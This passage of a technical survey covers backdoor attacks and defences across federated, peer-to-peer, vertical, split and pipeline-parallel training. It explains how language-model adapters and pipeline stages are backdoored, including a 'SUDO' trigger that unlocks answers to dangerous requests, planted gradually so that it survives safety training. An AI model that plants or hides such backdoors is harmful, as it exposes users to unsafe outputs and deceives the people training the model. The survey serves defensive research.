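Under secure aggregation, the server still has the sum and the new global model, so it can measure accuracy, add noise, or let clients vote on the model as in BaFFLe. It can also shrink the whole sum, but this doesn't replace clipping individual updates. If an attacker supplied 300 of a total of 303, shrinking the total to a tenth also shrinks the honest contributions, and 99% of what remains still comes from the attacker. A client that attacks repeatedly might attract suspicion if abnormal sums keep appearing in rounds it joins, but one that attacks once is much harder to identify.

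Defenders can also check inputs when the model is in use. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images but become very active when a trigger is present. The server uses a small clean data set to set an activation threshold for each class, and rejects predictions when the threshold is exceeded. They report that the method detected all poisoned images in a model with a 99% attack success rate. This figure means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that rejected every image would also detect all the poisoned ones. An attacker could also choose a trigger that activates neurons the main task already uses.

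### Proving that a hidden update is short

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a hidden number has a certain property without revealing the number. Bonawitz and colleagues considered such proofs too demanding in 2017, when a single one would have required more resources than their whole protocol. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) made them efficient enough to test on small neural networks.

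In RoFL, each client sends a commitment to every weight change $w_i$, which fixes the value without revealing it. The main part of the commitment is $g^{w_i}h^{r_i}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r_i$ is the client's total mask for that weight. Multiplying the commitments from all clients gives

$$\prod_i g^{w_i}h^{r_i} = g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The server learns the sum of the masks from the unmasking step, uses it to remove the second factor and recovers the sum of the weight changes. To prove that its update is no longer than the bound $S$, the client also commits to the square of every weight change and proves that the squares add up to less than $S^2$. It must separately prove that each change is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. For example, the square of 500 is 250,000, which equals 0 modulo 1,000, so without this proof a very large change could pass as no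 change.

Creating the proof for 262,000 weights took 157 seconds on a powerful cloud machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, and the server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proof and add the commitments.

A faster version limits each weight change separately instead of the total length, and checks only a random sample. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their values, so they can't adjust those values to the sample. If at least 0.5% of the changes exceed the limit, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing them all to one in 100 million. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds but left traffic at 51 megabytes per client. An attacker who exceeds the limit in only a few weights would probably escape detection. Lycklama and colleagues regard this as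 a hypothetical attack requiring great sophistication. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) reject a similar sampling scheme because a large change to one or a few weights can corrupt a model. Sampling is therefore hard to recommend against an attacker who knows about it.

ACORN reduces the traffic by having each client commit to its whole update at once. To prove that a value $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$, the client shows that $c = x(t-1-x)$ is not negative. If $c$ is a non-negative integer, $4c+1$ is a sum of three squares, so the client can prove that it knows three integers whose squares add up to $4c+1$. With $t = 8$ and $x = 3$, $c$ is 12 and $4c+1 = 49 = 6^2+3^2+2^2$. With $x = 9$, $4c+1$ is −71, which cannot be a sum of squares. A second, looser proof rules out values large enough to wrap around the modulus.

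A training round with ACORN's length proof took each client 100 seconds for a ResNet-20 with 273,000 weights, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone, and traffic rose by 1%. Lycklama and colleagues estimated that RoFL would take 2,250 seconds and 36 times the traffic for the same network. Compressing the updates cut RoFL's time to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. The two groups used different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable. ACORN's proofs took about three times as long on a Pixel 6 Pro phone as on the laptop used for most of the tests.

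Bell and colleagues also compared the traffic per client for 1,000 clients and 262,000 weights. Their table includes *EIFFeL* (2021), in which clients check one another's updates:

| Protocol | Traffic per client | Can a cheating client block the sum? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected updates | 0.7 MB | no |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1.0 MB | yes |
| RoFL | more than 51 MB | yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | yes |
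| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB | no |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | no |

ACORN-detect stops the aggregation when a client cheats, so an attacker who can't plant a backdoor could still hold up training. ACORN-robust identifies cheating clients and removes their updates, but with 1,000 clients it needs more than ten exchanges of messages per sum. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three, regardless of the number of clients. Clients send encrypted updates, the server adds them up, and a smaller group of clients helps it recover the key for the total. This works as long as malicious clients and dropouts together make up less than a third of the clients in the round and less than a third of the helpers.

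All these protocols use a single server. Armadillo and ACORN-robust protect privacy only from a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages. RoFL and ACORN-detect are meant to protect privacy even from a server that violates the protocol. Ma and colleagues dispute such claims, arguing that the usual security proofs fail once clients must also prove that their inputs are valid, unless the commitments have additional properties.

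### Backdoors that pass a length check

Even a perfect proof only enforces a norm bound, so a backdoor that works through updates with small norms can still enter the model. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one malicious client among 30 per round on handwritten digits and one among 40 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker acted in a single round, a norm bound stopped three attacks designed to work within such a bound, including Neurotoxin.

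When the attacker took part in every round, backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, stayed below 10% accuracy. Backdoors for rare inputs reached 50%, after 75 rounds for European-style sevens and 500 rounds for Southwest planes. Adding a pixel pattern to the common inputs made them behave like rare ones and raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. The bound also became less effective with more attackers. On digits, even the backdoor for common inputs exceeded 50% accuracy when 27% of the clients in each round were malicious.

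The server in these tests set the bound at 1.5 times the median length. Under secure aggregation it can't measure lengths, but clients can report their own. False reports from a small minority hardly move the median, so the server doesn't need proof that the reports are true. Lycklama and colleagues say that reporting lengths reduces privacy only marginally, and point to cryptographic protocols that can approximate the median without revealing them.

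### Checking secret shares

With two servers, clients don't need computationally heavy proofs. A client that wants to report 300 can split it into 812 and 488, which add up to 300 modulo 1,000, and send one number to each server. Either number alone looks random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all clients, and the two totals together give the overall sum.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds a length check to this scheme. Before adding an update to the total, the servers jointly calculate its squared length from the shares and learn only whether it exceeds the bound. Multiplying hidden numbers requires specially related random numbers, which would normally take two servers a lot of work to generate together. In ELSA, the clients supply these numbers and the servers verify them. Each client needs to send only one message, so it can then go offline without disrupting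 the sum.

With 48 clients and 273,000 weights, ELSA took 7.3 seconds and RoFL took 2,229 seconds, a figure Rathee and colleagues quoted from the RoFL paper. Total traffic was about 4 gigabytes in both systems. In ELSA, each client sent about 44 megabytes, much more than in ACORN, and the servers exchanged the rest.

ELSA's speed depends on two servers that do not collude. If one server cheats, the updates remain private because each client sends a digest of the messages the servers should exchange, which the honest server can compare with what it receives. But the length check and the sum may be wrong, so a corrupt server could let a scaled backdoor through. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, describes this weakness in ELSA and three related systems.

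Finding a second operator is also difficult. Companies working on federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up split trust, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. Rathee and colleagues do cite two real uses, Firefox telemetry and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications. A company could run both servers itself, but Ma and colleagues think it could rarely keep them properly isolated from each other.

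EIFFeL needs only one server because the clients hold the shares and verify one another's updates. It can enforce rules other than norm bounds, and a limited number of malicious clients can't block the result. But its traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. With just 100 clients and 10,000 weights, the traffic per client was 94 megabytes, about 3,000 times the size of an unprotected update.

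If the servers or clients use the shares only to check each update's length, repeated attacks on rare inputs succeed just as they do with RoFL. Rathee and colleagues note that their method extends to other defences that judge each update independently. That excludes Krum and the median, which compare updates with one another.

### Robust rules on hidden updates

The geometric median is the easiest robust rule to combine with secure aggregation because RFA, which approximates it, needs only a few secure sums. However, RFA relies on clients to calculate their own weights honestly.

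Krum and the coordinate-wise median are much harder to compute under secure aggregation. With 1,000 clients, Krum needs 499,500 pairwise distances, each calculated over every weight in the model, and the median compares hidden values for each weight. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that such rules would require general-purpose secure computation, for instance among all the clients, which has prohibitive overhead.

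Aggregating clients in groups is a compromise with less overhead. With 1,000 clients, the server could obtain 100 sums for groups of ten, instead of one sum for everyone, and take the median of the group averages. A heavily scaled update would distort only one group's average and have little effect on the median. Each client would also share masks with only nine others instead of 999.

This weakens both privacy and detection. Each update is hidden among ten instead of 1,000, and a server that controlled nine members of a group could subtract their updates and read the tenth. The server must also never obtain sums for overlapping groups in the same round, because the difference between two sums can reveal a single client's update. Averaging reduces an unscaled malicious update to a tenth of its size, but if honest updates vary independently, it reduces their variation only by a factor of about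 three. The malicious update therefore stands out about a third as much as it would if the server inspected each update individually.

Grouping clients also spreads the influence of attackers. In random groups of ten, about 10% of groups contain at least one attacker if 1% of clients are malicious. This rises to 40% of groups with 5% malicious clients and 65% with 10%. A median of the group aggregates can't guarantee a good result once more than half of them are corrupt, so attackers who control only 10% of clients can exceed its limit.

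### Trusted hardware

A server with a trusted execution environment can run a program in memory that the server's operator can't read. The hardware signs a description of the program, and clients check this signature before sending encrypted updates. The program can decrypt the updates there and apply any rule, including Krum, FLAME or clipping, without a zero-knowledge proof. The clients' traffic stays close to the size of their updates, and most of the extra work is in running and securing the hardware.

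Clients must trust the hardware manufacturer and the program running on the hardware, and attackers may still find ways to extract data from the protected memory. Running the chosen aggregation rule inside the hardware does not make it better at stopping backdoors, so edge-case poisoning that passes Krum on visible updates will also pass it there.

Google has moved towards trusted hardware for its Gboard keyboard. In 2023, Bell and colleagues described secure aggregation as in use in large deployments for predictive typing, but they measured ACORN's proofs only on a research implementation. The system that Daly and colleagues presented in 2026 runs the training itself in trusted hardware, not just the aggregation of updates, which rules out model replacement by a client. But if a phone uploads poisoned text, the privacy protection would prevent the operator from reading that text to find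 out who sent it.

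## Peer-to-peer training, divided models and shared language-model fine-tuning

In the systems described so far, a server combines updates to one complete model. Other forms of shared training drop the server, divide the model among the parties, or train only a small addition to a large language model. These changes affect what an attacker can send, who receives it and which defences still apply.

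### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each participant, or node, keeps its own model. In every round, a node trains its model on its own data, sends the model to its neighbours in the network, and averages the models it receives with its own. A malicious node sends a backdoored model, which reaches its neighbours directly and all other nodes through them.

The attacker's influence depends on how many neighbours each node has, not on the size of the network. If every node has three neighbours and averages their models equally with its own, the attacker supplies a quarter of each neighbour's average, even in a network of thousands. Suppose a backdoor requires one parameter to rise from 0 to 1, only the attacker has made this change, and its neighbours have no links to one another. The attacker can ignore the models it receives, so its own parameter stays at 1. After one round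 of averaging, the parameter is 0.25 in the neighbours' models. After two rounds, it is 0.31 there and about 0.06 in models two steps from the attacker. If honest training did not lower the parameter, it would eventually approach 1 in every model in the network.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) examined how much an attacker's position in the network matters. Three of the 60 nodes were malicious. They poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by ten. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, attackers at well-connected nodes were about twice as successful as attackers at random ones. By 97% accuracy, the attack worked well from any position, so a well-connected position mainly makes it work sooner. An attacker who could see only a fifth of the network did almost as well in the end as one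 who could see all of it (98% compared with 99%).

Syros and colleagues conclude that networks with a few highly connected hubs are the most vulnerable. But their hub network also had more links than the others (576, compared with 360 and 166), so the hubs may not be the only cause of its vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, the attack also progressed quickly in a random network, which has no comparable hubs.

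Position matters more for DBA, in which each attacker trains on one piece of a trigger, because a piece may have little effect on distant nodes. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, found that DBA's success fell sharply when the attackers were unevenly spread over the network. Since attackers cannot choose their positions, the researchers had them estimate the distances between them and organise accordingly:

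1. Each attacker trains its model to give an arbitrary label to an image of its own. For example, it might label a shark as a ship in a classifier that has no class for sharks.
2. The other attackers record how strongly their own models pick up this label during the first 100 epochs. The effect is weaker further away.
3. A small neural network, trained beforehand on another peer-to-peer system, converts these records into distances. Attackers close to one another then form a group.
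4. Each group divides the full trigger among its members and reassigns the pieces at random every round.

With ten attackers among 40 nodes in a ring, the attack success rates under two training algorithms were:

| Attack | DSGD | Swift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DBA | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| Full trigger | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| DBA in three groups | 83.1% | 80.1% |

Ordinary DBA did worse than the full trigger, as it did with random sampling on a server. Grouping the attackers helped, but the lead over the full trigger under Swift was only 2 points and depended on the number of groups. With five groups, success was 75.2%, lower than with the full trigger. DBA-DFL is also among the studies in which Lian and colleagues found no comparison with the same attackers using the full trigger. A quarter of the nodes were malicious, so the experiment shows little about what a few attackers could achieve.

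### Detection by neighbouring nodes

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, measured how a backdoor spreads from a single attacker in a network of 16 nodes with three neighbours each. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose above 80% among the attacker's neighbours and above 60% on average among all honest nodes. The average still reached 55% when honest nodes rejected half of the malicious updates, and 34% when they rejected three quarters. After the attacker stopped, the success rate fell by only 30 points in 80 rounds, and it rose quickly when the attack resumed. A detector therefore has to catch most malicious updates before the neighbours pass the backdoor on.

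A node with three neighbours receives too few models to identify an unusual one by comparison. The detector proposed in the same paper, Argus, instead searches each received model for a possible trigger for every class, much as Neural Cleanse does. Like BackdoorIndicator, this search can wrongly flag an honest model trained on uneven data. The node therefore requests search results from the sender's other neighbours. Searches on a backdoored model tend to produce similar patterns, while false alarms produce scattered ones that differ from node to node. If enough neighbours report a similar pattern, the node rejects the model, and it eventually cuts off senders whose models keep failing the test.

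This comparison makes a large difference. With moderately uneven data and two malicious nodes, the local search alone rejected 75.7% of all updates. With confirmation by neighbours, the figure was 13.3%, close to the attackers' one-eighth share of the nodes. These are the main-task accuracy and then the attack success rate in that setting and on two other data sets:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
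| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.2% / 72.4% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| Two clipping bounds | 38.4% / 24.9% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 47.4% / 15.1% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| Argus | 53.3% / 1.7% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |
| Attackers known and excluded | 54.7% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |

The second row shows a defence by Syros and colleagues, in which each node clips its neighbours' updates much more tightly than its own. In their tests, it reduced attack success to zero with model accuracy at 96%, but the attackers had scaled their updates by ten, which clipping counters directly. The clipping bounds also need tuning for each task.

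In these experiments, the attack lowered main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.5 points compared with excluding the attackers. A node might still miss this loss because it has no attack-free run for comparison. The attackers never averaged the honest models into their own, so their models drifted away from the honest ones and became easier for Multi-Krum to reject.

With Argus in place, attack success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.8% to 13.1% across eight triggers, and was highest for a cross in the centre of the image. When two attackers were next to each other in a ring, the honest node beside each of them had no honest witness to consult, and attack success on those two honest nodes reached 48.5%. When four of eight nodes were malicious, Argus detected only 16.4% of their updates, and average attack success was 26%. Argus searches for small patches, so it does not cover semantic triggers. The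 search also makes each round on Tiny-ImageNet take nine times as long.

### Vertical learning: parties with different features

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. An insurer might want to use data from a clinic and a maker of fitness trackers. Each partner passes its data through its own network $f_i$ and sends the insurer the resulting embedding. The insurer's network $F$ combines the embeddings into a prediction:

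$$\hat y = F\left(f_1(x_1),\,f_2(x_2),\dots,f_N(x_N)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is partner $i$'s data about one person. The insurer compares the prediction with the true label and sends each partner the gradient for its embedding, which the partner uses to update its own network.

A malicious partner contributes embeddings instead of model updates. The insurer does not dilute these by averaging them with other clients' contributions. It also needs new embeddings for every later prediction, so the partner can insert the trigger itself when the model is in use. However, the partner sees neither the labels nor the insurer's network, so it cannot relabel examples and has to find out which ones already belong to the target class.

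Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Villain*, solve this problem with a single example whose label the attacker knows. Suppose a bank is learning to predict who will repay a loan, and the attacker knows one customer who did:

1. When the bank requests the embedding of another customer, the attacker sends the known customer's embedding instead. If the other customer also repaid, the prediction should be about right, and the bank returns a small gradient. If not, the gradient is larger.
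2. The attacker tests promising candidates in this way until it has a set of customers who probably repaid.
3. It adds a trigger to these customers' embeddings, changing the entries that matter most and varying the trigger slightly at random.
4. Since the bank has labelled these customers correctly as having repaid, its network learns to associate the trigger with repayment. The attacker can later add the trigger to the embedding of any loan applicant.

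Bai and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% on six data sets, with only 1% of examples poisoned.

A later comparison is much less favourable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, ran nine attacks with the same training settings. Besides CIFAR-10, which researchers split artificially by cutting up the images, they used five data sets with more natural divisions between the parties. These are the success rates of Villain and two other attacks, averaged over target classes:

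| Data set | Classes | Villain | LMP | BackSplitVFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Satellite | 4 | 15.1% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 0.04% | 36.4% | 72.1% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 26.3% | 58.3% | 98.8% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 40.9% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| NUSWIDE | 2 | 55.3% | 100.0% | 82.0% |

Villain may be even weaker than its scores of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on NUSWIDE suggest, because a trigger with no effect would score about the same if the test inputs include the target class. On KUHAR, Villain also cut main-task accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4%, which the party running the model would surely notice.

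Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the shared settings, because earlier papers had each chosen their own networks and optimisers. Those settings may suit Villain badly, but a real attacker could not count on better ones. LMP and BackSplitVFL did better, but they had more information to work with. They need several examples from the target class, while Villain needs only one.

The researchers consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has even one labelled example. A partner may not know what the model predicts or how many classes it has, and without that knowledge none of the existing attacks would work. This view is probably too strict for some partnerships. A telecommunications company that supplies billing data for credit checks can guess what the bank is predicting, and an employee who takes out a loan and repays it would provide a labelled example. On the satellite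 data, nearly all the attacks also did best when the target was the most common class, so forcing the model to predict a rare class would be harder.

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) proposes a different way to infer labels, as part of an attack that needs no trigger. In a well-trained model, examples with the same label have similar embeddings. The attacker uses auxiliary data with known labels to find the centre of each group, then assigns the remaining examples to these centres. This does not depend on gradients from the server, but the attacker again needs labelled data. Zhao and colleagues found that embeddings contain little information about the labels until the partner's network has learned useful features, so the attacker also has to wait. Gradients, by contrast, were informative only early in training.

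The party that makes the predictions can inspect all the embeddings, and some attacks are easy to spot. BackSplitVFL limits its triggered embeddings to the largest size found among clean ones, but a threshold at the 99th percentile still catches them. Removing a suspected partner is difficult, however, because every prediction requires an embedding from every partner, so the others would usually have to rebuild the system. The specialised defences that Zhao and colleagues reviewed all need embeddings known to be clean. Those meant to recover the correct prediction mostly fail, even when they block the attacker's chosen output.

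### Split learning: parties with different layers

Split learning divides a network by layers. In its basic form, a client runs the first layers on its own data, a server runs the rest, and clients take turns training. A malicious client can poison its inputs or labels, and the next client continues from the altered model without averaging it with any others. According to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), backdoors can therefore survive many rounds of training by honest clients.

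Planting a backdoor is harder for a malicious server because it does not see the clients' data. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tried two methods, one using a substitute for the client's part of the network and the other using an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Split learning was highly resistant to both, though a better method might still succeed.

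### Shared fine-tuning with adapters

Organisations that want to adapt a large language model together usually leave its original weights alone and train a small adapter. In the most common method, LoRA, each selected weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The clients train and share only $A$ and $B$. For LLaMA-2-7B with $r=32$, this can come to about 17 million numbers, a quarter of a percent of the model. If the server averages these numbers with FedAvg, the algebra of model replacement applies to them unchanged. The attacker's target can now be a whole response, such as a refusal, a hostile opinion or instructions for something dangerous.

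*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that assumes malicious clients send unusually similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then measures each client's number of links, its average distance from the others and how often it lies on the shortest path between other clients. The server uses a clustering algorithm to find a majority of clients with similar measurements, and gives all other clients zero weight.

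Suppose six honest clients have no links and four malicious clients are all linked to one another. FedGraph's descriptions of the honest clients are identical, even though their updates may point in very different directions, so the honest clients form the majority group. FLAME clusters the updates themselves and can mistake differences among honest updates for an attack. FedGraph's weakness is that a lone attacker also has no links and would look just like the honest clients, as it may under FoolsGold.

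In the experiments, up to four of ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in each of 20 rounds. Chen and colleagues adapted five existing methods of poisoning text and measured how often the model gave the attacker's output both without and with the trigger. These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Attacker's aim and method | FedAvg, without / with trigger | FedGraph, without / with trigger |
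| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative opinions, CTBA | 3.0% / 92.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Refusals, CTBA | 1.0% / 91.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Refusals, VPI | 0.0% / 75.8% | 0.0% / 18.0% |
| Harmful answers, Sleeper | 45.0% / 57.0% | 0.0% / 21.0% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, BadNets | 51.0% / 73.2% | 34.2% / 45.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but three of these rows exceed that. Under FedAvg, the attacks aimed at harmful answers mostly made the model unsafe with or without the trigger, so they damaged its safety training in general more than they planted a backdoor. FedGraph removed that general damage in the fourth row, but the trigger still produced harmful answers 21% of the time. In the sentiment task, the 29% to 50% success rates that remained across all models and methods were often no higher with the trigger than without it, so much of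 that success probably reflects ordinary errors.

### Poison spread across honest clients

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling a client. Federated instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and answers, often relies on unverified crowd-sourced or third-party data, so poisoned examples can reach many honest clients. In experiments, poisoning less than 10% of the training data produced attack success rates above 85% and left performance on the main task largely intact. The trigger can be a phrase the attacker inserts or a feature that already occurs in the text.

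Defences designed for malicious clients did not stop this attack. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio helps explain why. It treats the backdoor as a weak signal that builds up as the server combines updates. In a simplified example, each of ten clients has poisoned data that push a weight up by 0.01 and other data that move it about 0.03 in a random direction. In any one update, the push is a third as large as the random noise. Averaging the ten updates leaves the push at 0.01 but reduces the noise to about 0.0095, so the two are roughly equal.

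When every client has a little poisoned data, averaging preserves the poison's effect because the clients share it, whereas it would dilute the effect of a single malicious client. Client filters fail because they look for differences between clients. FedGraph excludes small groups of clients in unusual agreement, and clipping shortens unusually long updates, but neither pattern appears when all the clients are poisoned. Excluding every client with poisoned data could mean excluding nearly all of them, so each client would have to screen its training data, or the operator would have to test the finished model for backdoors.

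### Language-model adapters without a server

Organisations can also exchange adapters directly, which combines the risks of shared fine-tuning with those of peer-to-peer training. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, placed one attacker among 16 nodes and trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". For the first twelve rounds, the refusal rate on honest nodes stayed close to that of a run without an attacker, so a group that tested its models only in those rounds would have missed the attack. The rate then climbed steeply, reaching 78% on the worst-affected node by the last round, compared with 5% without an attacker.

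Argus cannot help here because it finds triggers by gradually adjusting pixels, and words do not allow such gradual changes. The same paper's defence, Chorus, tests how each adapter responds to prompts:

- The receiving node shows the adapter an example in which a request with an arbitrary trigger word gets a refusal, then sends a new request with that word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal more readily than clean ones, even when the word is not the attacker's trigger. All nodes that received the adapter share their scores, and reject it if most of the scores exceed 25%.
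- The nodes also collect refusals that the adapter produces without having seen an example of one. They then measure how much showing it such a refusal raises the probability that it will repeat it. If the adapter has already memorised the sentence, the example has less effect than it would on the receiving node's own adapter.

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, Chorus cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. It detected every malicious adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. In the main setting, the two tests missed 10% and 8% of malicious updates when used separately and none when used together. AlignIns, the detector that compares the directions and signs of updates, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of malicious ones.

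Chorus needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and both tests check only for refusals. A backdoor that made the model recommend a certain product would not produce the phrases they search for. A defender could presumably adapt the tests to another output, but would have to know what kind to expect.

### Pipeline training across the internet

Parties who do not know one another can pool their computers to train a model that is too large for any one of them. In pipeline parallelism, they cut the model into stages of consecutive layers, and each party holds one stage. A party receives activations (the intermediate numbers from the previous stage), processes them and passes the results on. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. A party holding a middle stage sees neither the input text nor the output text, so it cannot poison the training data.

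It does control its own layers, however. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, used this to plant what they describe as the first backdoor in pipeline-parallel training. They divided LLaMA-3.2 1B Instruct into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The attack has two phases:

1. Before the shared training starts, the attacker downloads the public base model and trains only the second stage. The model learns to answer dangerous requests that end in "SUDO" and to give the safe response otherwise. The attacker saves the difference $\Delta$ between its trained stage and the original.
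2. During the shared training, which uses conversations about finance, the attacker adds $0.1\,\Delta$ to its stage every 25 steps. After ten additions, it has inserted the whole difference.

With the trigger, the model responded safely to 6% of dangerous requests, compared with 80% after fine-tuning without an attack. Its error on the finance data barely changed. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker added all of $\Delta$ at the start instead of gradually, the attack was more conspicuous and this safety training erased the backdoor.

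The defences from federated learning do not transfer easily, because nobody else in the pipeline holds a copy of the second stage to compare with the attacker's. If several pipelines trained in parallel and averaged their copies of each stage, the honest copies would dilute the added difference, much as in FedAvg. The attacker might then have to scale up the difference, and the other parties could try to detect that.

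This demonstration covers one small model and one training data set, although Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the data. That claim is plausible because the preparation does not use the finance conversations, but other data could interfere with the backdoor more. The attacker also has to know which layers it will hold, or prepare a separate $\Delta$ for each possible stage. Ersoy and colleagues leave adapters to future work. They also state that the attack would work in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, but they tested only fine-tuning on example conversations. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in response to the model's own outputs, and it is not known whether this would weaken or preserve the backdoor.

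## How realistic the attacks are in deployed systems

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call federated learning generically vulnerable to backdoors because the server has to accept updates from participants whose data and training it cannot check. Other researchers reply that most experiments let the attacker control more clients, and take part in training more regularly, than anyone could in a large deployed system. All the success rates on both sides come from simulations, so the two sides disagree mainly about which simulated conditions are realistic.

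### The case for general vulnerability

An operator that trains on millions of phones cannot vet their owners or reject every unusual update, and if it uses secure aggregation, it cannot see individual updates. An attacker may also need very few clients when the server uses plain averaging. In the Reddit experiment, eight of about 83,000 were enough for model replacement.

Later papers also claim success with few malicious clients. *DOPA* (2025) presents an attack that uses a single malicious client. Honest clients with different data move the model in different directions during training, so the attacker simulates several of these training paths and searches for a trigger that works along all of them. The paper reports attack success rates of 70% to 100% in most scenarios. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024) describes an attack that none of the tested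 defences adequately stopped.

These results are good evidence that defences can fail, but operators cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is. One client is a much larger share of a simulated population than of a real fleet. DOPA also optimises its trigger, so part of its success may come from weaknesses that a model trained without malicious clients would also have.

### How often the server samples an attacker

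Suppose $K$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server samples $m$ clients at random. The probability that a round contains exactly $k$ malicious clients is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{m-k}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

For a common simulation, with 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 sampled per round, this gives:

| Malicious clients in the round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
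| Probability | 33% | 41% | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |

When the server randomly picks ten of the 100 clients each round, at least one attacker is present in about two rounds out of three. But the original repeated DBA attack had four attackers in every round, which random sampling would produce less than once in a hundred rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calculates that an attacker would have to compromise at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of four or more being picked in a round. This figure assumes that the server can pick the same client more than once in a round. If it can't, 69 are enough.

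Chen and colleagues also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%. That is correct for one particular client with a 10% chance of selection in each round. With ten malicious clients, the chance that all five rounds include at least one of them is about 13%. Random sampling therefore makes close coordination unlikely, but a tenth of the clients still supply a tenth of the updates in the long run.

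*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two common assumptions about participation. Fixed-pool tests make a constant share of clients malicious, while fixed-frequency tests have one malicious client take part in every $n$-th round. With ten clients per round, an attacker in every tenth round supplies 1% of the updates, the same average as one malicious client among 100 sampled at random. However, the randomly sampled attacker has a 35% chance of missing the next ten rounds and a 12% chance of missing the next twenty. Honest training can erase much of a backdoor during these gaps, so attacks at fixed intervals are easier to sustain even when the average is the same.

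The size of the population matters more than the schedule. An attacker who controls a tenth of the clients has ten of them in a system of 100, but 100 million in a system of a billion phones.

### Limits on attackers in large fleets

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimate how many clients an attacker could realistically control in a production system. They put the limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Earlier studies of attacks that degrade the model had assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling even 25% of them would mean compromising 250 million Android devices.

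Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they knew such systems unusually well but also had an interest in the systems' reputation. The researchers based the limits on surveys and discussions among experts, so the limits are informed estimates rather than measurements.

Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly argue that attacks on deployed systems would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify their software, rent access to an existing botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for modified devices, and might need engineers to keep the malicious training code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with these resources could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer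 might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably control the server as well.

Here is how often an attacker would appear in a fleet of a billion phones at their two limits:

| Compromised phones | Sampled per round | Rounds with at least one attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million (0.1%) | 1,000 | 63% |
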